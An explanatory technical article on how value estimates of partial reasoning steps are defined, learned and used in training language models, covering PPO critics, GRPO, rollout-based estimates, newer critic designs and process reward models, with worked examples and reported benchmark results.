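# Learned value estimates of intermediate reasoning steps in language models

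## What is a value estimate of a reasoning step?

A value estimate is a numerical prediction, based on a language model's unfinished solution to a problem, of how likely that solution is to end in success. Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and current models usually write out intermediate reasoning before they answer a mathematics or programming problem. Each token comes from a random draw, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, and the outcome is still uncertain partway through a solution.

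Developers use value estimates to choose which unfinished solutions to continue. In training, a solution may run to thousands of tokens but only its final answer is scored, so developers also use the estimates to work out which steps led to that score. The definitions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for the results of its actions.

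### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions possible in each, a rule for which state follows, and a reward. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the version for language models. The state $s_t$ is the prefix, which is the problem plus everything written so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token. The policy $\pi$ is the model, which gives each possible next token a probability. Choosing a token appends it to the prefix, so the current state and action fully determine the next state. The reward is 0 until the end, when a correct final answer earns $R=1$ and a wrong one $R=0$.

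*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses the same framing, but one action is a whole line of the solution instead of a single token. The size of an action matters little for the definitions, because the change in value over a line is the sum of the changes over its tokens.

The value of a prefix is the expected reward if the policy carries on from there. With a reward of 0 or 1, that is a probability:

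$$V^{\pi}(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R\mid s_t]=\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(R=1\mid s_t)$$

The action value, written Q, is the probability of success if the model takes a particular action first and the policy continues afterwards. Averaging Q over the actions the policy might take gives back V:

$$Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)=\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(R=1\mid s_t,a_t),\qquad V^{\pi}(s_t)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_t)\,Q^{\pi}(s_t,a)$$

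In text, an action leads to exactly one new prefix, so $Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)=V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})$. Papers on reasoning steps therefore use "Q-value" and "value" for what is often the same number. In a board game, Q and V can differ a good deal because the opponent has yet to reply.

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average choice at that prefix. By the identity just given, it equals the change in the probability of success:

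$$A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)=Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)-V^{\pi}(s_t)=V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})-V^{\pi}(s_t)$$

At the last action there is no next prefix to evaluate, and the advantage is $R-V^{\pi}(s_T)$.

All of this concerns true values, which nobody has. A learned estimate $\hat V$ gives instead a temporal-difference (TD) error, the change between successive estimates plus any reward received:

$$\hat\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

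Here $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, which work on reasoning usually sets to 1, and $\hat V$ is zero once the solution has ended. If the value estimates were exact, the TD error would equal the advantage. Because they are not, the TD error also includes their errors. With $\gamma=1$, the TD errors from any point to the end add up to $R-\hat V(s_t)$, the difference between the result and the prediction at that point, so each TD error is one step's share of that difference.

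Wang and colleagues also derive an identity that makes plainer what a change in value means. Write value as odds, success against failure, and take logarithms:

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})}-\log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)}=\log\frac{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,R=1)}{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,R=0)}$$

A step raises the value when it appears in a larger share of the continuations that succeed than of those that fail, even if the step is false.

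### A worked example

How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6? There are 25 multiples of 4, 16 multiples of 6 and 8 multiples of both (the multiples of 12), so the answer is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. Suppose a model writes this:

1. There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6. Multiples of both appear in each count, so subtract them once.
2. A multiple of both 4 and 6 is a multiple of 24, and there are 4 of those.
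3. 25 + 16 − 4 = 37.
4. The answer is 37.

A prefix has far too many possible continuations to enumerate, so researchers usually sample some. A rollout is one sampled completion, run to its final answer, and the share of rollouts that succeed is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 128 rollouts per prefix. The example below uses invented counts and only eight rollouts per prefix, which give a coarse estimate.

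| Prefix | Successful rollouts | Estimated value | Change made by the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 4 of 8 | 0.500 | |
| Through step 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.750 | +0.250 |
| Through step 2 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.625 |
| Through step 3 | 0 of 8 | 0.000 | −0.125 |
| Through step 4 | finished, reward 0 | | 0.000 |

Step 2 lowers the chance of success the most, taking the odds from 3 to 1 in favour to 7 to 1 against. That is a factor of 21, so by the identity above, a step like this one is 21 times as common among failing continuations as among successful ones. The four changes in value add up to −0.5, the final reward of 0 minus the starting value of 0.5. A score based on the final answer alone would have given all four steps the same mark.

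Real solutions show drops just as steep. Wang and colleagues examined one in which a model correctly found that an expression equals zero in a particular case, then wrote that x = 0 was the only solution. The estimated probability of success fell by 0.992 after that claim. In another solution, a correct step in a counting argument raised the estimate by 0.430.

The average value across all of a policy's rollouts stays the same from one step to the next, because the advantages of its possible actions average to zero. Bachmann and colleagues prove that the average across rollouts that end correctly never falls. But only 15 to 45 percent of individual correct solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, met their test for a steady rise, depending on which of six models wrote the solutions.

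### Correctness, likelihood of success and progress

People use "step quality" to mean whether a step is correct, how likely success is after it, or how much the step changed that likelihood. These can easily differ, but they agree on step 2 above, which is false, leaves a low chance of success, and caused a large drop in that chance.

Suppose the model had opened by restating the question: "We need the integers from 1 to 100 that 4 or 6 divides." The restatement is correct, but the value is 0.5 both before and after it, so the advantage is zero. Setlur and colleagues use a restated question as their example of a step that does not help. But a step can be necessary even if it leaves the value unchanged. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of long multiplications, which a model may do reliably but cannot skip. The value stays the same because it already reflected the likelihood that the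 model would do the multiplication and succeed.

A correct step can also lower the probability of success. In one AIME solution that Bachmann and colleagues analyzed, the model applied a standard inequality between averages. The inequality holds, but it gives a bound too loose to solve that problem, and the probability of success dropped sharply. That solution recovered, but most continuations from the same point did not. Value also depends on what is difficult for the model solving the problem. On a problem about walking speeds, value hardly rose while a small model set up and solved the equations. Most of the increase came later, when the model substituted a known number into an equation it already had. A human marker would have judged setting up and solving the equations to be harder than the substitution.

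Ranking steps by the value they reach can also give a different order from ranking them by how much they change the value. Setlur and colleagues give an example in which one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising prefix and another raises it by 0.20 from a less promising one. The first step still ends with the higher value, so a search that keeps the highest-value steps would keep it even though it lowered the chance of success.

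Errors that a solution later repairs are the hardest case for definitions of a correct step. One of the eight rollouts after step 2 succeeded. Suppose it continued: "But 12 is already a multiple of both, so the right count is 8, and the answer is 33." The reward is 1 and the value has risen back to nearly 1, although the solution still contains a false statement. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines correctness on prefixes and treats any extension of an erroneous prefix as erroneous, so the repaired solution stays wrong to the end. *OPV* (2025) instead instructs its checking model to count a step as correct if a later revision properly fixes it. Value needs no rule for repaired errors because it can fall after the error and recover after the repair.

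Steps that follow an unrepaired error are also hard to classify. In step 3 of the example, the arithmetic is correct but the premise is false. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider the correctness of such steps ambiguous, and they asked the human experts who annotated the 3,400 solutions in *ProcessBench* to mark only the earliest error. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found an error in 3.5 percent on GSM8K (grade-school problems), 18.8 percent on the harder MATH set, 32.2 percent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH. The solutions came from open models of 2024 and the rates would differ for newer ones, but the error rate rose with difficulty for every model in the study.

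Researchers disagree about what a step score should measure. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) hold that correctness is intrinsic to the reasoning and should not depend on which solver continues it. On their view, a rollout estimate wrongly credits an incorrect step when the solver later corrects itself, and wrongly penalises a correct step when the solver later makes a mistake. Setlur and colleagues in effect treat correctness as the wrong target. They argue that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer, so a score meant to produce more right answers should reward any step that makes a right answer more likely.

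Much of this disagreement is about purpose. The 1 in 8 after step 2 is too high if the aim is to find errors, but it is the right sort of answer if the aim is to predict what this solver will achieve from here, in which case zero would be wrong. People with either aim call their scorers process reward models, which hides the difference. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges both uses of the term in a footnote before settling on correctness.

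### The same prefix under different policies

The superscript $\pi$ in $V^{\pi}$ indicates that value depends on both the prefix and the policy that continues from it. The same prefix can have a different value under a different policy, even when the reward rule stays the same.

A simple way to build a stronger solver is to let the original one make K attempts from a prefix and have a perfect checker pick out a correct one if there is any. If one attempt succeeds with probability Q, then, as Setlur and colleagues note, the stronger solver succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q)^K$. Applied to the example:

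| Prefix | One attempt | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 0.500 | 0.938 | 1.000 |
| Through step 1 | 0.750 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Through step 2 | 0.125 | 0.414 | 0.986 |
| Through step 3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Step 2 lowers the value by 0.625 for the single-attempt solver but by only 0.014 for the best-of-32 solver, which nearly always recovers from it. The best-of-32 solver's large drop comes at step 3, where the arithmetic is sound, because it never succeeds after that step. The last row assumes that 0 of 8 means exactly zero, which eight rollouts cannot establish. But if the true figure were 2 percent, best of 32 would succeed about 48 percent of the time after step 3, and the drop at step 3 would still be by far the larger one. The step that ruined the solution can therefore differ between solvers. As K grows, the value of any prefix that can still lead to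 success approaches 1 and the differences between steps vanish, which is why Setlur and colleagues find very strong solvers poor at telling good steps from bad.

Bachmann and colleagues held the solver fixed and varied the prefix, using reasoning that a better model had written. Qwen3-0.6B improved markedly on the 2025 AIME after receiving as little as 20 percent of the reasoning of the much larger Qwen3-32B. It also gained from the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a different family with a quite different writing style. Some of what makes a prefix good therefore carries over between solvers, though the prefix's value still depends on which model continues it.

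This matters for any learned estimate, since the training data come from some particular policy. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a step score $r$ into two parts. Write $q^{\pi_1}$ for the success probability under the policy that supplied the training rollouts and $q^{\pi_2}$ for the probability under the policy now in use:

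$$r-q^{\pi_2}=(r-q^{\pi_1})+(q^{\pi_1}-q^{\pi_2})$$

Better training can shrink the first bracket but not the second. A scorer that had learned the best-of-32 values perfectly would still overestimate the single-attempt solver's value after step 2 by 0.861. To test this, Qiao and colleagues compared a trained scorer's predictions with the results of 16 continuations that a weak two-billion-parameter model sampled from each prefix. The predictions were too high on problems like those in training, and by more on unfamiliar ones.

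In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) also found that widely used scorers are too optimistic, especially for weak solvers and hard problems, because the scorers aren't told which solver they are scoring. One remedy is to give the estimator information about the solver. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) describes an estimator that receives the prefix and the current policy's other rollouts on the same problem, with their rewards. Its estimates are much more accurate than those of an estimator without these rollouts. The problem persists to some degree during reinforcement learning because each update changes the policy, and therefore the value the estimator has to predict.

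### Where the idea came from, and where estimates come from now

Reinforcement learning and game-playing programs used value functions long before anyone applied them to written reasoning. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, evaluated positions with a trained network instead of simulating play to the end of the game, and *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) bases its evaluator of reasoning steps on that design. In an early version for language models, *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020) trained a model to predict whether a proof search would resolve each goal that came up. The estimate was the probability the model gave to the token that stood for success, so it needed no extra network. Verifiers for mathematics came later. Setlur and colleagues trace them from 2021 work by Cobbe and colleagues, on models that predict whether a complete solution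 is right, to scorers for individual steps. Human raters supplied the first step labels, and later projects replaced these with rollout counts, which made the scorers value functions again.

One source of value estimates now is a critic, or value head, which is a network, or an extra output layer on one, that learns to predict the final reward while the policy is being trained. Another is a process reward model, usually a separate language model that scores each step. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* that such a model computes its score from the prefix alone, so it can be used while a solution is still under way.

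The third source is the solving model's own judgement. *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models* (2025) scores each step by combining the model's evaluation of the step with the probability the model assigned to generating it. Gadetsky and colleagues place a plus or minus sign after each step and measure the probability that an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model assigns to each sign. This gives a judgement of the step's correctness, which can be low even when success is almost certain, as in the repaired solution above.

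## How do value heads learn, and how accurate are they?

Most critics for language models are used in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that repeatedly samples solutions from the policy and makes a small update to it. PPO uses the critic's estimates to work out how much credit or blame each token gets for the final result.

### How PPO trains and uses a critic

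Developers usually build a critic by copying a trained language model and replacing its output layer with a value head, which gives a single number instead of a probability for every possible next token. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes two common starting points: the model before reinforcement learning, or a reward model, which scores finished responses. One pass through the network gives an estimate for every prefix of a solution.

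The critic then learns by regression. The policy writes a batch of solutions, a checker marks the final answers, and training reduces the squared difference between the critic's estimates and the return, meaning the total reward from that point on. When the only reward comes at the end, every prefix of a solution has the same return, $R$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\big(\hat V_\phi(s_t)-R\big)^2\right]$$

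The critic can learn probabilities even though every training target is 0 or 1. If solutions succeed from some prefix with probability $p$, the expected squared error of predicting $v$ is $(v-p)^2+p(1-p)$, which is smallest at $v=p$. But a long prefix almost never occurs twice, so the training data usually contains only one outcome for it, and the critic has to estimate $p$ largely from the outcomes of similar prefixes.

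PPO next turns the estimates into advantages. It does so by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the TD errors from the current token onwards and gives later ones less weight:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\hat\delta_{t+l}$$

The number $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=0$ only the current TD error counts, so a token's advantage is the change in the critic's estimate. At $\lambda=1$, with no discount, the advantage is $R-\hat V(s_t)$. The table shows the advantages under three settings for the failed solution about multiples of 4 and 6, with each step treated as one action and the rollout estimates used as the critic's output.

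| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct method) | +0.250 | −0.457 | −0.500 |
| 2 (false claim) | −0.625 | −0.744 | −0.750 |
| 3 (sum from the false claim) | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 4 (final answer) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Step 1 was a good step, but its estimated advantage is −0.5 at $\lambda=1$ because this solution failed. Three quarters of the solutions that continue from step 1 succeed, so over many of them the estimate averages 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25, its true advantage. A high $\lambda$ therefore gives estimates that are right on average but noisy, and lowering it reduces the noise but adds error from the critic.

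The advantages serve as weights in the policy update. Let $\rho_t$ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

A positive advantage makes a token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, and larger advantages in either direction have a stronger effect. The clip removes any benefit from raising or lowering a probability by more than a fraction $\epsilon$, often 0.2, in one round. The critic's estimate affects the policy only through these advantages, not as an input. At $\lambda=1$, it affects the noise in the update but not its average direction.

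Developers normally discard the critic after training because the policy can write solutions without it. A released model then contains a value estimate only if the policy's own weights encode one.

### Why many developers dropped the critic

Training a critic takes a lot of memory. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that a critic is typically the same size as the policy. Kazemnejad and colleagues needed 112 gigabytes of extra GPU memory to train one for a model with 7 billion parameters. Critics are also hard to train, which *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) attributes to the reward usually arriving only on the last token. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that researchers have no established best practice for learning a value function from a language model.

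Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), needs no critic. The policy writes a group of solutions to the same problem, 64 of them in that work, and GRPO compares each solution's reward with the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

GRPO gives every token in a solution the same number. If four of eight solutions to the counting problem succeed, each token of a failed solution gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1, including the tokens of a correct first step. The group average is a Monte Carlo estimate of only the value before the first token. GRPO performed about as well as PPO while using less memory and computation, and it and similar methods became the popular choice for training reasoning models.

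Researchers who want critics back argue that on long tasks, one score spread evenly over thousands of tokens gives little information about which tokens mattered. In a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that he fully expected value functions to come into use, though he thought they would only make reinforcement learning faster, not allow anything otherwise impossible.

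### How well ordinary critics judge steps

A common check on a critic is explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that its estimates account for. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured 0.7 to 0.9 for their PPO critics, but found that many individual estimates were inaccurate. Using a 7-billion-parameter model and the MATH problems, they compared the critic's estimates with success rates over 256 rollouts per prefix. The share of estimates within 0.05 of the rollout figure rose during training but peaked at about 65 percent. The critic gave high estimates to some nearly hopeless prefixes and low estimates to some promising ones. When it had to pick the best of five possible next steps from the same prefix, it did little better than chance for most of training.

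Both results can be true because problems differ far more in difficulty than alternative next steps usually differ in value. A critic that recognises hard problems can account for most of the variation in returns and still be unable to compare steps. The errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that this is because the critic partly memorises its training data, which opening steps resemble more closely than the more varied later ones.

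Wang and colleagues tested whether a critic's estimate moves in the right direction as a solution proceeds. At each of five points in the training of Qwen3-8B-Base, they sampled 512 solutions and ran 128 rollouts from each of nine positions in every solution. Wherever the rollout estimate changed between positions, they checked whether the critic's estimate changed in the same direction. The two agreed in 50.34 percent of cases at the first training point and 45.91 percent at the last, while guessing would give about 50 percent. In the solution that wrongly declared x = 0 to be the only answer, the critic's estimate rose by 0.036 when the chance of success collapsed.

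### Replacing the critic with rollouts

VinePPO drops the critic and keeps the rest of PPO. It samples nine rollouts from each step and uses their success rate as the value, which is possible because the policy can restart from any text prefix. Kazemnejad and colleagues used VinePPO to train models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, and both outperformed models trained with PPO and GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. Each round of training took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and up to twice as long for the larger one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner, in a third of the time for the small model and two thirds for the larger. The VinePPO and PPO runs differed only in their value estimates, so this is good evidence that poor estimates were limiting PPO's performance.

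### Repairing the critic's training

PPO failed when solutions became very long. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) saw solutions shorten and accuracy fall soon after training began. They traced this to critics initialized from reward models. A reward model learns to score complete responses and gives low scores to unfinished text, so its estimates rise as a solution gets longer. Each increase counts as a positive TD error, and GAE adds these up into large advantages for the earliest tokens, which pushed the policy towards short answers. Their remedy, value pretraining, is to freeze the policy and train the critic on the policy's solutions until the estimates settle, before starting PPO.

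Yuan and colleagues also changed the critic's targets. Implementations of PPO commonly use $\lambda=0.95$ for both these targets and the policy's advantages. With that setting, a reward contributes only $0.95^{100}\approx0.006$ of its size to the target a hundred tokens earlier, so the critic learns early values almost entirely from its own later estimates. They set $\lambda=1$ for the critic and kept 0.95 for the policy. With both changes, which they call VC-PPO, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 41.9 percent on AIME problems, compared with 5.6 for ordinary PPO and 35.8 for GRPO. Without the separate settings of $\lambda$, it scored 29.4. In a run that allowed longer solutions, VC-PPO scored 48.8 on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9, but their scores were nearly equal on science questions and competitive programming, which made up little of the training data.

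*VAPO* (2025), by the same group at ByteDance, builds on this work. It sets the policy's $\lambda$ to $1-1/(\alpha l)$ for a solution of $l$ tokens, where $\alpha$ is a constant. The weights on later TD errors add up to about $\alpha l$, so each advantage draws on a longer stretch of text in a long solution than in a short one. With the same base model, VAPO scored 60.4 on AIME 2024, more than ten points above DAPO, a refined form of GRPO. But VAPO also changed the clipping, added training on correct solutions, and sampled solutions in groups, so the gain does not isolate the effect of a better critic. When Wang and colleagues ran VAPO on smaller models with shorter solutions, it averaged 32.0 against PPO's 34.6 with 4 billion parameters, and 37.6 against PPO's 37.5 with 8 billion.

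A categorical critic still takes a single pass through the network, but its output layer predicts a probability distribution over values. In *Start Classifying* (August 2026), the critic spreads probability over 101 narrow bins covering the range of possible values. PPO uses the average of that distribution as the value estimate, and the policy update stays the same. Each training target is a small bell curve centred on the observed return, so a prediction in a neighbouring bin is penalised less than one far away.

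This raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics competitions from 15.9 to 18.7 percent, while DAPO reached 16.0 percent. A critic with only two classes, success and failure, reached 15.5 percent, and one with 101 bins but no smoothing reached 14.9 percent, so neither classification nor a larger output layer explains the gain.

In this study, the ordinary critic mainly erred by being too optimistic about solutions that were likely to fail. On AIME 2024 prefixes with a true chance of success below one half, its squared error was 0.296, against 0.121 for the categorical critic. This optimism distorts the weights in the policy update by making the advantages of failed solutions too negative and those of successful solutions too small. The ordinary critic gave failed solutions an average advantage of −0.60 and successful ones +0.23, while the categorical critic gave both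 an average advantage of about 0.46 in size. The experiments covered only Qwen models of 4 to 7 billion parameters.

### A critic that reasons before it scores

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that better training can improve value models only so much, because one pass through a network may be unable to express the value function. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, has a fixed number of layers, so an ordinary critic performs the same number of sequential steps on every problem. With realistic numerical precision, such a network can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve.

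Earlier theoretical work constructed decision processes in which computing the best achievable value is P-complete, meaning as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, as complexity theorists widely assume, no transformer of fixed depth can represent those value functions in one pass, however many parameters it has. Writing out intermediate reasoning helps because each new token allows another pass. Given polynomially many tokens, a transformer can solve every problem in P.

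The proof applies to specially constructed decision processes. It doesn't show that predicting success on a mathematics problem is similarly hard, and Shan and colleagues acknowledge that practical limits on reasoning length leave a gap between the theory and their method. So they tested the prediction that larger ordinary critics would be no better. They froze one policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, with ten training runs at each size. The test used 14,190 prefixes with 16 rollouts each. Error stayed about the same from the smallest critic to the largest, but varied sharply between runs of the same size.

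The theory predicts this pattern, but difficulty in training could also produce it. The categorical critic also works in one pass, and it improved with only a different output layer and loss. Limited expressiveness is therefore at most part of the problem, as Shan and colleagues also say.

Their alternative, GenAC, is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a score. Its prompt contains the problem, the partial solution, the size of the solving model and that model's recent average success rate. The instructions are to judge how hard the problem is, infer how capable the solver is, look for progress and errors, and end with a whole number from 0 to 10, which GenAC divides by ten. GenAC first learns the format from examples written by OpenAI's GPT-5. It is then trained by reinforcement learning with the reward $1-(R-\hat v)^2$, which is highest on average when $\hat v$ equals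 the true probability of success. GenAC scores a solution about every 120 tokens and writes roughly 300 tokens of reasoning for each score.

These critics had lower error than ordinary ones at every size, and the error fell as they grew. They were also better at choosing between continuations. Shan and colleagues sampled several continuations of the same text, estimated the value of each from 32 rollouts, and counted how often a critic gave its highest score to the best one:

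| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | GenAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.604 | 0.711 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.492 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.204 | 0.332 |

Even GenAC failed to pick the best of eight candidates two times out of three. Some of those misses are probably harmless, because 32 rollouts cannot reliably separate candidates of similar value, so even a perfect critic would be marked wrong at times.

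GPT-5 is far stronger at mathematics than the 8-billion-parameter solver, but it predicted that solver's success poorly. Its mean squared error was 0.129 when the prompt described the solver and 0.164 when it did not, compared with 0.051 for GenAC after training and about 0.067 for an ordinary critic trained on the same solver. Shan and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-5's lack of experience with the solver.

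GenAC improved the trained policy much less than it improved the critic. After 200 training steps, the policy trained with GenAC averaged 51.9 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4 for VC-PPO and, for two methods without a critic, 50.2 (GRPO) and 49.9 (RLOO). Two further runs of VC-PPO scored 51.2 and 50.9, while GenAC had only one run. Its lead over the best VC-PPO run is 0.7 points, about the same as the spread among the VC-PPO runs. Shan and colleagues estimate that GenAC took 4.5 times as much computation as GRPO in total and slightly more than twice as much as VC-PPO, and that VinePPO, with four rollouts per prefix, would take nearly eight times as much as GRPO.

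### Building the estimate from its changes

Wang and colleagues kept the single pass and changed how the critic puts its estimates together. Their method, Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO, October 2026), uses the relation between changes in log-odds and the tokens of successful and failing solutions. The relation follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the chance of success after the policy writes token $a_t$:

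$$\Pr(R=1\mid s_t,a_t)=\frac{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,R=1)\,\Pr(R=1\mid s_t)}{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The same rule with $R=0$ gives the chance of failure. Dividing one equation by the other cancels $\Pr(a_t\mid s_t)$. The left side becomes the odds of success at the new prefix:

$$\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})}=\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)}\cdot\frac{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,R=1)}{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,R=0)}$$

Each token multiplies the odds by a factor, so the log-odds at any prefix are the log-odds for the problem alone plus one term for each token since. The derivation assumes a fixed policy, a reward of 0 or 1, and a value strictly between 0 and 1.

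An ordinary critic estimates each prefix separately, and the change between two prefixes is whatever is left after subtraction. TPPO's critic outputs one number $f_\phi(s_i)$ per position, adds them up, and converts the total to a probability with the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$\hat V(s_t)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t}f_\phi(s_i)\Big)$$

Training still uses only the final result, with a cross-entropy loss in place of squared error. A term added early in the solution affects every later estimate, so it receives the combined error signal from all of them. Wang and colleagues point out that the learned terms need not equal the true ratios in Bayes' rule.

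In a controlled test, three critics were trained on the same frozen policy. The ordinary critic predicted the direction of change correctly 50.5 percent of the time when trained with squared error and 50.7 percent with cross-entropy. TPPO's critic, which also used cross-entropy, was correct 52.7 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 51.7 to 53.8). On changes large enough to stand out from the noise in the rollouts, the ordinary cross-entropy critic was correct 51.1 percent of the time and TPPO's critic 53.9 percent.

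The policies improved by much more. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.6 percent with PPO to 41.6 percent with TPPO for Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 37.5 to 45.9 percent for Qwen3-8B-Base. GRPO scored 35.4 and 38.5 percent on the same two models. Coding scores for a 9-billion-parameter model rose by 7.0 points on average. Llama-3.2-3B gained less, at 3.6 points, and GRPO came within a point of TPPO on that model.

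### Can so small a rise explain the gains?

Accuracy starts near chance, so the rise from 50.7 to 52.7 percent almost quadruples the margin of correct directions over wrong ones, from 1.4 to 5.4 in every hundred. PPO averages over a very large number of tokens, so a weak signal can add up. The two-point gap also widened when each critic trained alongside its own policy, to between 3.9 and 6.8 points at the last four of the five checks.

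But one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons suggests that better accuracy on direction explains only part of TPPO's gain over PPO. Switching the ordinary critic from squared error to cross-entropy barely changed its accuracy on direction in the controlled test. In full training, the same switch produced a policy better than standard PPO's but not as good as TPPO's. The loss also matters to TPPO, since a version with squared error deteriorated early and ended well below the others.

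Wang and colleagues also computed reference advantages using rollout estimates instead of the critic's. At the last four checks, TPPO's advantages had the same sign as the reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's. This is weak evidence of the critic's accuracy. When all 128 rollouts from a prefix end the same way as the original solution, the reference advantage is exactly zero, and the scoring rule counts any positive or negative advantage as a mismatch. TPPO's estimates always lie strictly between 0 and 1, so its advantages are always positive for a success and negative for a failure. Its score is therefore the share of prefixes where the reference is not zero, however accurate its estimates are.

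That share depends on the policy that wrote the solutions, and the two methods were scored on different policies' solutions. The published counts show how often the rollout estimate changed between neighbouring positions, which is a rough guide to how many prefixes were still undecided. The difference between the methods on that count closely follows the supposed gain in accuracy:

| Policy updates | TPPO's gain in matching signs (points) | TPPO's excess share of stretches with a changing rollout estimate (points) |
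|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 15.3 | 13.8 |
| 300 | 16.6 | 14.8 |
| 400 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| 500 | 19.4 | 19.0 |

The improvement more likely comes from a steadier critic. The main experiments used $\lambda=1$, where the critic serves to reduce noise in the policy update, and how well it does so depends on the overall level of its estimates as well as their direction. On AIME solutions, TPPO's estimates were closer to the rollout figures than PPO's at every position measured. TPPO's estimates also change slowly, typically by about 0.002 in log-odds per token, from a starting value near 0.49. During training, TPPO produced smaller policy gradients than PPO, and its policy's token choices stayed more varied for longer.

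## What do process reward models learn to predict?

A process reward model (PRM) learns to predict the labels in its training data, so the meaning of its scores depends on where those labels came from. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses "PRM" only for a model that judges whether the current step is correct. It calls a model that estimates the chance of reaching the right answer a "value model".

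The training loss ties the scores to the labels. A typical PRM is a language model that gives a score $r$ after each step, and training compares $r$ with a label $y$ through the cross-entropy loss:

$$-y\log r-(1-y)\log(1-r)$$

The average loss is lowest when the score equals the average label, as with the critic's squared error. With 0/1 labels, a perfectly trained model's score is therefore the probability of a positive label, given the text so far. The table applies this to four common kinds of label. The last column applies it to the false claim about multiples of 24 in the counting example, after which one rollout in eight succeeded.

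| Label | Ideal score | Score after the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| A person marks the step correct or incorrect | Chance that a labeller accepts the step | near 0 |
| A language model marks the step | Chance that this judge accepts the step | near 0, if the judge notices the error |
| Share of rollouts that succeed (soft label) | Value under the policy that wrote the rollouts | 0.125 |
| 1 if any of 8 rollouts succeeds, otherwise 0 (hard label) | $1-(1-V)^8$ | 0.656 |

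### Labels from people

Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared training on final answers with training on people's judgements of steps. *AutoPRM* (2024) restates their rule for labellers, which was to find the first step with a significant error. A step has such an error if its reasoning is incorrect or if nobody could reach the right answer without revising it, so even this early definition depended partly on what could follow the step. On grade-school problems the two kinds of training gave similar final-answer accuracy, but Uesato and colleagues recommend step feedback, or an approximation of it, when the reasoning itself has to be sound.

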